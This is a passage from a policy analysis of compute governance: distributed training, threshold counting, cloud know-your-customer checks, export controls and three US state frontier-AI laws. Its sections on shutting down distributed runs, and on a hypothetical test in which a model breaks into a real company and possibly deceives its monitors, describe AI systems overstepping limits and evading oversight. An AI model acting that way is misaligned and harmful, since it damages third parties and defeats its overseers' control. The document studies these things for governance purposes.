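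The other two runs in the table used different methods. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) started with a finished model and trained it further through reinforcement learning. This suits scattered machines because most of them only have to attempt tasks, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they caution that the decentralised method may not be the cause. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis-8B split the model itself between machines so that a contributor with a small chip could take part. Over 40 days, the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster.

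In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest community training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Compute for community runs had been growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times for frontier models. If both trends held, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because organisers would struggle to assemble enough chips. Prime Intellect, which has organised community runs, used a conventional cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3 model.

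### Counting the same run four ways

A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Laws set these thresholds differently, but each law has to specify which compute to count. Suppose a rule applies above 100 units of compute, and a developer trains one model with 150 units at three sites. The developer owns the northern site, which provides 60 units. It rents the southern site (50 units) and the eastern site (40 units) from the same cloud company, and the eastern site is abroad.

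| What the rule counts | Largest total | Above 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per cluster | 60, at the northern site | No |
| Compute per provider | 90, at the cloud company | No |
| Compute per developer | 150, plus any other work | Yes |
| Compute per finished model | 150 | Yes |

The developer has done nothing improper and may have chosen the sites for their electricity. Under the first two rules, it still has nothing to report. If the country hosting the eastern site counts only work on its own territory, it finds 40 units, regardless of the rest of its rule.

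Counting per developer has a different weakness. A second company that trains six unrelated models with 20 units each reaches 120 units and has to report, although none of its models is large. If the rule is meant to identify powerful models, counting per model is better. But if developers only have to report finished models, the report comes too late to affect the training, and a run that the developer abandons after 140 units is missed. Requiring the developer to report the planned total before training starts, and to correct it if the plan changes, would deal with both problems.

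Reports from the sites can still help to check the developer's figure if they identify the run. Otherwise, an authority that receives reports of 60, 50 and 40 units can't tell whether they describe one model or three. If each site instead reports the whole run's 150 units, the authority could mistakenly add the three reports together and get 450. A shared reference number for the run would prevent both problems.

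The rule also has to specify which compute counts as training. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that attempted tasks used about four times as much compute as those that updated the model. If the rule didn't mention the attempts, an honest developer could count only the updates and report about a fifth of the total, even though the model could not have learned without the attempts.

Equal compute doesn't always produce equally good models. If Epoch AI's estimate for eight copies is right, a 150-unit run over eight sites produces a model about as good as a 100-unit run at one site. A compute threshold would then be somewhat too strict on the scattered run, but that error is tolerable for a safety rule and small compared with missing two-thirds of the run.

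### Which problems remain when nobody is hiding anything

Kryś and colleagues identify four governance problems: compute structuring, training runs that are harder to detect, training runs that are harder to shut down, and the spread of capabilities. Some of these problems involve developers who want to avoid the rules, while others arise even when a developer cooperates fully.

*Compute structuring* means deliberately dividing a run to stay below a threshold. A lawful developer doesn't do this, but its run can fall below the threshold by accident, as in the three-site example. Fixing that requires a better unit of counting, not more surveillance. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make deliberate structuring more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used simulations to test whether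 distributed training could weaken threshold rules, and concluded that regulators need to account for it when designing them.

*Detectability* is an authority's ability to find out that a large training run is taking place. Authorities have been able to assume that such a run needs one enormous data centre, which is hard to overlook. Several ordinary-sized sites attract less attention, though a lawful developer can manage this problem by telling the authority about them. The problem remains for everyone else in the chain. The cloud company in the example knows that it rented out two sites, but its accountability horizon ends at its own customer, so it may not know that they were training the same model or that a third site existed. If the developer has no duty to report, the authority may learn about the run only when the model comes out.

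*Shutdownability* is the ability to stop a run or a model that turns out to be dangerous. The design that makes scattered training reliable also makes it harder for an outside authority to stop. INTELLECT-1's software removed any server that sent no signal for six seconds and carried on with the others. Google's newer system can continue with updates from a single site. In the example, a court could shut down the eastern site, but training would continue at the other two.

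The developer can stop all three, but it has to plan for this. In the system that Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe, the sites never wait for the synchroniser, so if an engineer switched off only the synchroniser, each site would apparently go on training its own copy. A reliable stop has to reach every site, and the developer should rehearse it. OpenAI's responders needed hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs, even though OpenAI itself ran the test.

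Community runs are harder to stop, but the current ones are still under someone's control. Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research are identifiable companies with staff. When INTELLECT-1 lost four of its twelve servers at once, its organisers decided to resume from a saved copy of the model, so they were evidently in charge. Kryś and colleagues are more worried about a future network in which the participants coordinate directly and nobody is in charge. They report that people in the field have recognised the lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

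The *spread of capabilities* is mostly a concern about community runs, which could give many more people access to powerful models. Linking one company's data centres does nearly the opposite, because it helps the largest developers keep growing. Low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a model needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain relevant.

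They don't discuss theft at length, but it is a related problem for a lawful developer. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. In the earlier example of four data suppliers, a breach at any one exposed only a quarter of the work. With four training sites and the same odds, there is still an 18.5% yearly chance of at least one breach, but a single breach would expose the entire model. (The method behind Pluralis-8B avoids some of this risk, since each machine holds only part of the model.) The developer therefore has to protect every site equally well, including any it rents.

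Records depend more on the developer's habits than on the number of sites. When updates arrive in no fixed order, nobody can repeat the run exactly without knowing the order in which they arrived. Google's system can log that order and replay the run from the log, which would be very useful to an auditor if the developer keeps the log together with the data and settings from each site. INTELLECT-1's organisers ran a public dashboard during training, then released the data and intermediate copies of the model. Outsiders can therefore check more about this run, which spanned three continents, than about most models trained in a single building.

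Kryś and colleagues also see a benefit in leaving data where it is. Hospitals in several countries, for example, could help train a model without sending patient records abroad, and each country could continue to apply its own privacy law. But the developer or organiser could not inspect all the data that shaped its model. If the model learned something harmful from one hospital's records, only that hospital could find the cause, and the others would first have to tell it that something was wrong.

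## Tracking compute through cloud providers, registers and inspections

Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't necessarily hide it, because a few companies own most of the sites that could take part. An authority could therefore track large runs through the owners of the chips. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, from customer checks like those at banks to inspections of data centres, and the United States has tried a few of them.

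### Few owners, many sites

Around a dozen companies have data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even if each company combines several locations, according to Transformer, which draws on the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. The data centres themselves are far more numerous. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which they considered enough for a large run at the time. Only a minority of those held AI chips.

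The most recent account of where AI chips are, *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), is less exact and gives no breakdown by owner. It reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that most chips are in the United States. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of proposed hardware controls, reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, and that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were at the leading edge.

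If these figures are roughly right, a government could ask a dozen companies what they have bought and to whom they rent it. Nobody could easily join this group in secret, because even a training run spread across several sites needs buildings, power and, for conventional training, a lot of new optical fibre. The government would have to count chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia's. A JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* found that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers had fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

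Concentration can also be misleading, because it measures a share of a growing stock of chips. Suppose the world has a million AI chips and the dozen largest owners hold 90% of them. If the stock grows tenfold and their share rises to 95%, ownership is more concentrated, but the number of chips owned by everyone else has grown from 100,000 to 500,000. Barnett worries about this absolute number, which he says is growing quickly in smaller countries. Heim and Pilz's argument works well for finding the largest runs, but it is little help in judging what others could do with the remaining chips.

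### What an owner doesn't know about a tenant

A cloud company that owns the chips may not know what its customer is doing with them. Its contracts normally prevent it from looking at a customer's code or data, and some companies sell *confidential computing*, which uses chip features to make looking technically impossible. The company can see that its machines are busy, but they would be busy whether the customer was training a large model or serving one to millions of users. The customer may also be a reseller with its own customers.

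When a developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, it knows exactly what is running on them, but it is also the company the authority wants to check. Heim and several co-authors have argued that rules for cloud companies should cover this internal use too, since a developer could otherwise avoid them by using its own data centres. This is sensible, but the developer would still be reporting on itself. An outside cloud provider is a useful source because it has less reason to understate the size of a training run, but the largest developers often don't use one.

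### Know-your-customer checks

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers treat very large customers roughly as banks treat customers who might be laundering money. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at about the level of GPT-4, a model that had cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would:

1. Identify the customer, including its directors and *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it, and check these details against government registries.
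2. Ask for a general description of what the compute is for and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
3. Add up the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.
4. Watch for changes, such as a project that grows well beyond its stated size or usage that looks like training when the customer had described something else.
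5. Report customers that match a high-risk profile to the government, and keep records of the large customers it accepted or refused.

The profile would include companies on US sanctions and export-control lists, customers with unclear funding, and anyone who requests much more compute than developers typically use for the best current models. The last criterion is the most useful for safety because the government could learn of an unusually large run before it starts. In other cases, the records would mostly stay with the provider until an investigator asked for them.

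The provider's total for each developer would overstate the compute used to train a single model. Egan and Heim note that a project can use two to four times as much compute as its final training run, because developers experiment first. Some developers would therefore face checks for models below the threshold, which is better than missing a model above it.

Companies may ignore reporting rules that regulators don't enforce, as many US banks did. The law required banks to report large cash transactions from 1972, but many ignored it until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. A cloud provider would be similarly tempted to overlook problems, since it would have to question its largest customers.

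### Estimating a run from the bill

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles for cloud providers: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers report and enforcing the rules by cutting off access. Much of this relies on information that providers already collect for billing and maintenance.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | How far can an overseer trust it? |
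|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes | A customer can fake some of it |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | Very hard for a customer to alter |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | A customer could disguise some patterns, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine | Some providers do | Similar to power and traffic |
| Code, data and training settings | No | The provider would need the customer's help to verify it |

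The chip-hours are enough for a rough estimate of compute. If a customer uses $n$ chips for $t$ seconds, each chip can perform at most $p$ operations per second, and the customer achieves a fraction $u$ of that maximum, then the compute is

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t.$$

For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform at most $10^{15}$ operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that maximum, perform about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the threshold were $10^{26}$, the customer would have passed the 50% warning. A provider that couldn't measure $u$ and assumed full use would get $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ and wrongly put the customer over the threshold.

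Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 34% utilization. This looks high, because an H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second in the number format common in training, and the same calculation with that figure gives about 38,000 chips. An authority would need to specify these assumptions, because otherwise two honest providers could report quite different totals for the same run.

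Finding out what kind of work the chips did is harder. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly generated the test data themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even 95% may not be good enough. If a provider has 1,000 large workloads, 20 of which are frontier training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will find 19 of the runs but also flag 49 other workloads, so most of its alarms will be false. The provider would have to ask those customers about their work before it reported anyone. It could do this for 68 customers, but not if it applied the same method to every small workload in the cloud.

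### Why providers would need to pool their records

In the earlier three-site example, even perfect checks by the cloud company would have found only 90 of the run's 150 units, so somebody has to add up the figures from every site.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information with each other, but acknowledged that US competition law might prevent this. They suggested official guidance or legislation to permit it. They also pointed to *private set intersection*, a technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

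Sharing the information directly would create a conflict that they don't discuss. Google and SpaceX both rent computing to Anthropic and compete with it. Each already knows how much Anthropic rents from it, but from pooled records each would also learn how much Anthropic rents elsewhere, and perhaps when its next large training run began. Reporting to a public authority would avoid most of this problem if the authority kept the reports confidential.

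Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that pooled reports from cloud providers could reveal a training run that a developer had deliberately split up. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that these providers know their customers, and that all of them report large workloads. The authority would look for workloads by the same customer that together exceed a limit, whether they run one after another or at the same time with data moving between them. It would also flag any customer using compute fast enough to finish a frontier run within about three years. Real runs typically take around 100 days, so this would catch customers with about a tenth of the usual number of chips, many of whom would have nothing to report.

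Their method fails if the parts of a run hardly need to exchange data. They thought this unlikely, mainly because the low-communication training they considered had involved models of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than those in later runs. They also treat outside traffic from a training cluster as suspicious, but a developer that openly trains across several sites produces the same traffic, so it is a reason to question the developer rather than accuse it. The paper makes a good case for pooling records but does not test its method on real provider data.

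### The American reporting rules

The United States came closest to such a scheme under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. Companies also had to report the location of any computing cluster with fast internal connections that was capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second.

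A developer with several sites could have fallen outside the rule for clusters. At $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, the limit of $10^{20}$ operations per second corresponds to 100,000 chips. Three data centres with 40,000 chips each would all have been below it, despite having 120,000 chips in total. The developer would still have had to report a large enough model, which is a good reason to have both kinds of rule.

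In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large model. Critics objected that checking all foreign customers would harm privacy and American competitiveness without doing much against hackers. For oversight of frontier AI, a bigger problem was that the rule didn't require checks on American customers. A provider would have had to report a large training run by a French developer, but an American developer reported its own runs and nobody else had to confirm the figures.

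In September 2024 the department proposed a second rule, which would have required regular reports on the large models and clusters covered by the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either proposal was final, and neither appears to have been finalized since. The revocation removed the main basis for requiring reports on large training runs. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in 2021, but that order concerned hacking, not the training of powerful models.

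The reporting rule for cloud providers under Biden's order never got past a proposal. Officials showed that they could write such a rule, but not that providers would apply it consistently or that anyone would use the reports. Ansari is therefore too generous in thinking the order demonstrated that such reporting is "operationally feasible".

### Chips rented in another country

American policy has since focused again on foreign customers, mainly to stop Chinese companies from using chips they aren't allowed to buy. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian company bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

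The chips stayed in Indonesia, so this wasn't smuggling. As of January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, did not count cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. It would let BIS license remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. The Senate had still not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

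On 16 November, BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Senate, and it took effect immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

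The rule extends the data centre's accountability to the final user, which is an improvement where a reseller sits in between. But the new check depends on the user's nationality, not on the size or danger of the work, so an American or British developer could spread a very large run over the same data centres without triggering it. A safety threshold based on the size of the work could miss users whose nationality would trigger the check. A know-your-customer scheme with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would probably never have flagged the INF Tech deal. Even if INF Tech's chips were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would need about 20 months at 34% use to reach that total.

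The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, shows why officials need to know both who uses the chips and where they are. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be a separate offence from renting them out. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents later inspected the company's premises with Singapore's police. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether someone sent servers or chips onward from Malaysia, contrary to the declarations. NDTV Profit reports that the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8% to 22% after the US export controls, but sales records can't settle the matter because a billing address doesn't show where the chips went.

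Nvidia has reportedly decided not to sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of theirs to Chinese companies. This is an odd limit because it restricts the share of chips a provider rents out, not the number. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent 50,000 to Chinese developers and still buy from Nvidia, though that is more than enough for a $10^{26}$-operation training run in 90 days. A provider with 2,000 chips would be cut off for renting them 1,100. Nvidia also has to find out who its customers rent to, and it profits from the sales it would have to refuse.

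### Which hardware measures are ready

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 measures by how close they are to use. These are the most relevant ones for scattered work:

| Measure | What it would establish | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Ready | Each provider sees only its own |
| Physical inspection | What is in the building | Ready | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
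| Know-your-customer checks | Who the customer is | Near-term | Customers can use several providers |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Misses chips that have already disappeared |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Doesn't show who is using it |
| Counting operations on the chip | Compute used | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of what a chip ran | Whether a report about the work is true | Needs research | Doesn't yet cover many chips together |
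| Remote switch-off | Nothing, but it could stop a run | Needs research | Few countries would accept it |

A *chip register* would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Starting with new chips would be easiest because so few factories make them. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have left no formal record, so a register begun today would be incomplete from the start.

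Location checks could test whether the register is still correct. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after $t$ seconds, the chip can be at most

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

from the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This is cheap, but it would only have helped with the suspected diversion at Megaspeed. INF Tech's chips would have passed every check, because they were where the Indonesian company said they were.

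Inspections have a similar limit. An inspector can count the chips in a hall and compare them with the register, but can't see what the chips were used to train last month. Checking that requires records, and a customer could object to showing its code or data. The long-term solution would be a chip that counts its own operations and proves what it ran without revealing the model. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips had them, or about five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work.

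The ratings are one author's reading of other people's work, and "ready" means only that the technique exists. Ansari himself finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK can independently verify the compute figures that developers report. Billing records and inspections that could verify these figures for rented chips already exist, so verification there mostly lacks a law and an authority with enough staff.

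### If training no longer needs a large cluster

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much stricter system. In his August 2026 paper, he asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Under this system, states would ban training above a compute threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and verify that other states were doing the same.

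Small clusters would stay unmonitored, which is safe only if nobody can combine enough of them to train a dangerous model. Advances in low-communication training would undermine this assumption. Barnett lists several responses:

- limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as Rahman proposed
- lower the size above which a cluster needs monitoring
- ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training
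- use intelligence agencies to find hidden runs

A run that needs 38,000 chips would take 38 unmonitored clusters if the limit were 1,000 chips per cluster, and 380 if the limit were 100. Organising 380 clusters in secret would be much harder, but the authority would also have to monitor every university and medium-sized company with more than 100 chips. It is doubtful that the authority could do this if it has struggled to track a dozen large owners.

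Barnett would also restrict research that makes distributed training better. This would heavily burden a developer like Google, which studies these methods partly to keep training running when chips fail, and it would be hard to enforce because much of the research is already public. His plan makes sense for a government that wants very high certainty, but he accepts that it is less useful for one that would tolerate more risk. Developers' own reports may be enough for such a government.

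### Cost, secrecy and control

Compliance with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. They expect compute checks to cost far less because the checks would affect only a handful of customers, all of whom already negotiate contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. This argument is convincing for the first few years. But the number of customers above the threshold will grow if the threshold stays fixed while developers use more compute, and it will grow faster if the authority lowers the threshold because training has become more efficient.

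How much privacy customers lose also depends on how far the checks go. Chip-hours reveal little about a model, and the provider already has them. Detailed logs of machine activity could expose more about the customer's data, and sending them abroad could conflict with European privacy law. Ansari describes a basic tension between privacy and verification, but the first steps sacrifice little privacy, since a government could learn the size and owner of a run without seeing any code.

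Concentration of power is a more serious objection, because some proposals would deliberately increase it. Barnett recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering those buyers towards cloud services, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. Cloud companies, some of which develop competing models, would then decide who can do much of the world's AI research. A corrupt government could use a chip register to find and pressure its critics. Remote switch-off is worse still, because the countries that control chip design could use it to disable another country's data centres. Nuclear inspectors, to whom advocates often compare such a system, work with the consent of the states they inspect and can't shut down a reactor from abroad.

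Customer checks and confidential reports carry less of this risk than control over the chips themselves. The government should also be able to check the providers, and a refused customer should be able to appeal. Otherwise, a provider could use a safety rule as an excuse to turn away a competitor.

### Whether anyone can govern compute in general

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure. Ansari, who summarises the argument, calls it the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

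Most of the proposals in this section don't require an authority to watch every computer that might contribute to an AI model. Mueller is right that no authority could, and trying to would lead to falling limits on cluster size like Barnett's. Banks report certain large transactions even though no government can see every payment, and the reports are useful because a few institutions handle most of the money. Cloud providers could report on a few very large customers in the same way.

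His argument becomes stronger as training requires less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that took 38,000 chips for 90 days would need only about 1,400 three years later. The dozen largest owners would then no longer be the only ones who could train it, and their records might not include the next developer to train one.

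## What AI laws require when work is contracted out

An authority could learn from cloud companies' records who is training a large model, but the newest AI laws make little use of those records. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and all three put the duties on the developer. The data suppliers, cloud companies and testers that do much of the work have no duties of their own under these laws.

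An invented project shows what this means in practice. A developer based in California, with revenue of $2 billion a year, does three things:

1. It trains a model on rented clusters in Texas ($7 \times 10^{25}$ operations) and Ohio ($2 \times 10^{25}$).
2. It buys training tasks from a data supplier and uses them for reinforcement learning, which takes another $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.
3. Before release, it has a contractor abroad test the model's hacking skills with the safeguards off.

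During the test, the model breaks into a real company and causes $3 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The contractor discovers the break-in on 1 March and doesn't tell the developer until 22 March.

### Three state laws and one regulated party

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the full text. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

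The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day. Some of its duties start only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

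The three laws share most of their wording. A *frontier developer* is, roughly, anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

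| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties? | Frontier developers, mostly large ones (§§22757.11–13) | The same (§§1420–1422) | The same (§§5, 10, 15) |
| How does compute add up across sites? | One total per model; silent on sites (§22757.11(i)) | The same (§1420(9)) | The same (§5) |
| Do later modifications count? | Yes (§22757.11(i)(2)) | Yes (§1420(9)(b)) | Yes (§5) |
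| Do affiliates count? | Towards revenue (§22757.11(j)) | Towards revenue (§1420(10)) | Towards revenue (§5) |
| Do contractors have duties? | Silent | Silent | Silent, but the audit covers the developer's controls (§10(d)(2)(C)) |
| Who reports a contractor's failure? | The developer, within 15 days, if it is a "critical safety incident" (§22757.13(c)) | The developer, within 72 hours, on the same condition (§1422(3)) | The developer, within 72 hours, on the same condition (§15(c)) |
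| Can an auditor reach a contractor's records? | No audit duty | No audit duty | Access to "reasonably necessary" materials; silent on contractors' records (§10(d)(1)) |
| Do whistleblower rules protect contract workers? | Silent; covers "employees" (Labor Code §1107(b)) | No whistleblower clause | Silent; covers "employees" (§§5, 20) |

### Adding up the compute

All three laws count the compute for the whole model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so the laws apply, even though neither cluster reaches the threshold alone and nor does the original training run, at $9 \times 10^{25}$. Rules that count each cluster or cloud provider separately could miss a model like this.

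The developer could still undercount its compute. The laws count compute used for "reinforcement learning", but they don't specify whether this covers the model's attempts at each task or only the updates that follow. If the attempts used four times as much compute as the updates, as in INTELLECT-2, a developer that left them out would report $9.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations and fall below the threshold.

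The two cloud companies could help check the total, but none of the laws requires them to. California may eventually improve on this. Its Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them (§22757.14(b)(5)). Cloud providers' billing records would be an obvious way to verify this.

The laws also differ on when a developer becomes subject to them. California and New York include a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, so a developer that planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning would qualify before it crossed the threshold. Illinois left out "intends to use," so its definition can be read as applying only once the model has passed $10^{26}$ operations, which in this case would be near the end of training.

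A corporate group might try to divide the work between two subsidiaries, one for the original training and one for the reinforcement learning. Their combined revenue would count, but the laws don't provide for adding up affiliates' compute. New York and Illinois partly address this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert (§1420(14) and §5). SB 53 has no such definition. The "acting in concert" wording probably doesn't cover a cloud company or data supplier that simply sells the developer a service, although a regulator could try to argue that it covers one that took part in the training itself.

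### A model that is neither released nor in-house

Under all three laws, giving a third party, such as a contractor abroad, access to a model does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report before an outside test. The exclusion makes sense, because treating outside testing as a release would discourage it.

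The laws have separate rules for *internal use*. A large developer's framework has to cover the risks from internal use, and the developer has to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But none of the laws defines internal use. A test at an outside company in another country doesn't clearly count, so a developer could plausibly leave it out of the summary.

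These laws therefore influence contractors mainly through the framework. It must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", and how it identifies and responds to incidents. If the developer promises in the framework that every tester will check the network before each run, it can be fined for breaking that promise. A vaguer framework creates less legal risk, so developers have an incentive to be vague. New York tries to limit this by requiring the developer to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase missing from the California and Illinois laws.

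Fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the company that the model attacked couldn't use the laws to seek damages.

The developer may also have told the public that its tests were isolated from the internet. All three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer relied on the contractor's assurance, its liability could depend on whether that reliance was reasonable. A developer that had seen network checks for each run would have a much better defence than one that had never asked for them.

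New York's law might not apply to the test. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State (§1425), and this model has so far existed in Texas, Ohio and a foreign country. The law would apply if the developer rented one of its clusters in New York instead, and probably once New Yorkers could use the model.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The registration lists owners, offices and contact people, but not clusters, contractors or unreleased models. An official could learn from it whom to call after the break-in, but not that a test was taking place.

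### Why the break-in might not be reportable

A developer has to report a *critical safety incident*, which all three laws define in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
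- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The invented break-in injured nobody and caused 0.3% of the required damage, so the first three don't apply. The fourth might, if the model had disguised its actions. The laws exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this was a test of hacking, so that exception probably wouldn't help the developer. A bigger obstacle is that the deception must target the *developer's* controls or monitoring, and here the contractor was watching the test. A lawyer could argue that the contractor was acting for the developer, but the laws are unclear on this point.

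By the same reasoning, most of the Irregular break-ins would probably not have been reportable, judging by what the companies have published about them. The theft of training tasks from a supplier like Mercor wouldn't be reportable either, because the definition covers theft of a model's parameters but not of its training material.

Suppose the break-in did qualify. The deadline would depend on when the developer found out:

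| | Starting point | Deadline if the developer learns on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 6 April |
| New York and Illinois | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that one occurred | 25 March |

The contractor's three weeks of silence don't count toward the developer's deadline, which starts when the developer itself discovers the incident. California could receive a report 36 days after the contractor found the break-in without anyone breaking the law. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours, also counted from its own discovery. The contractor could report the incident itself through the channel for members of the public, but it doesn't have to, and the states don't have to review such a report.

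Other customers of the same contractor might not learn anything from the incident report. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. There is no field for the contractor's name or the test setup. The public receives only anonymised annual figures, first due in California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. State officials may share reports with other agencies, but the laws give them no procedure for warning another developer that its contractor has a fault.

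New York has the best chance of fixing this without new legislation, because its law lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements, including on information after an incident (§1429). The office could use that power to require reports to include the contractor's name and the network settings.

### What an Illinois auditor could see

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the annual independent audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. Earlier drafts of New York's law also included audits, as well as whistleblower protections, but legislators dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

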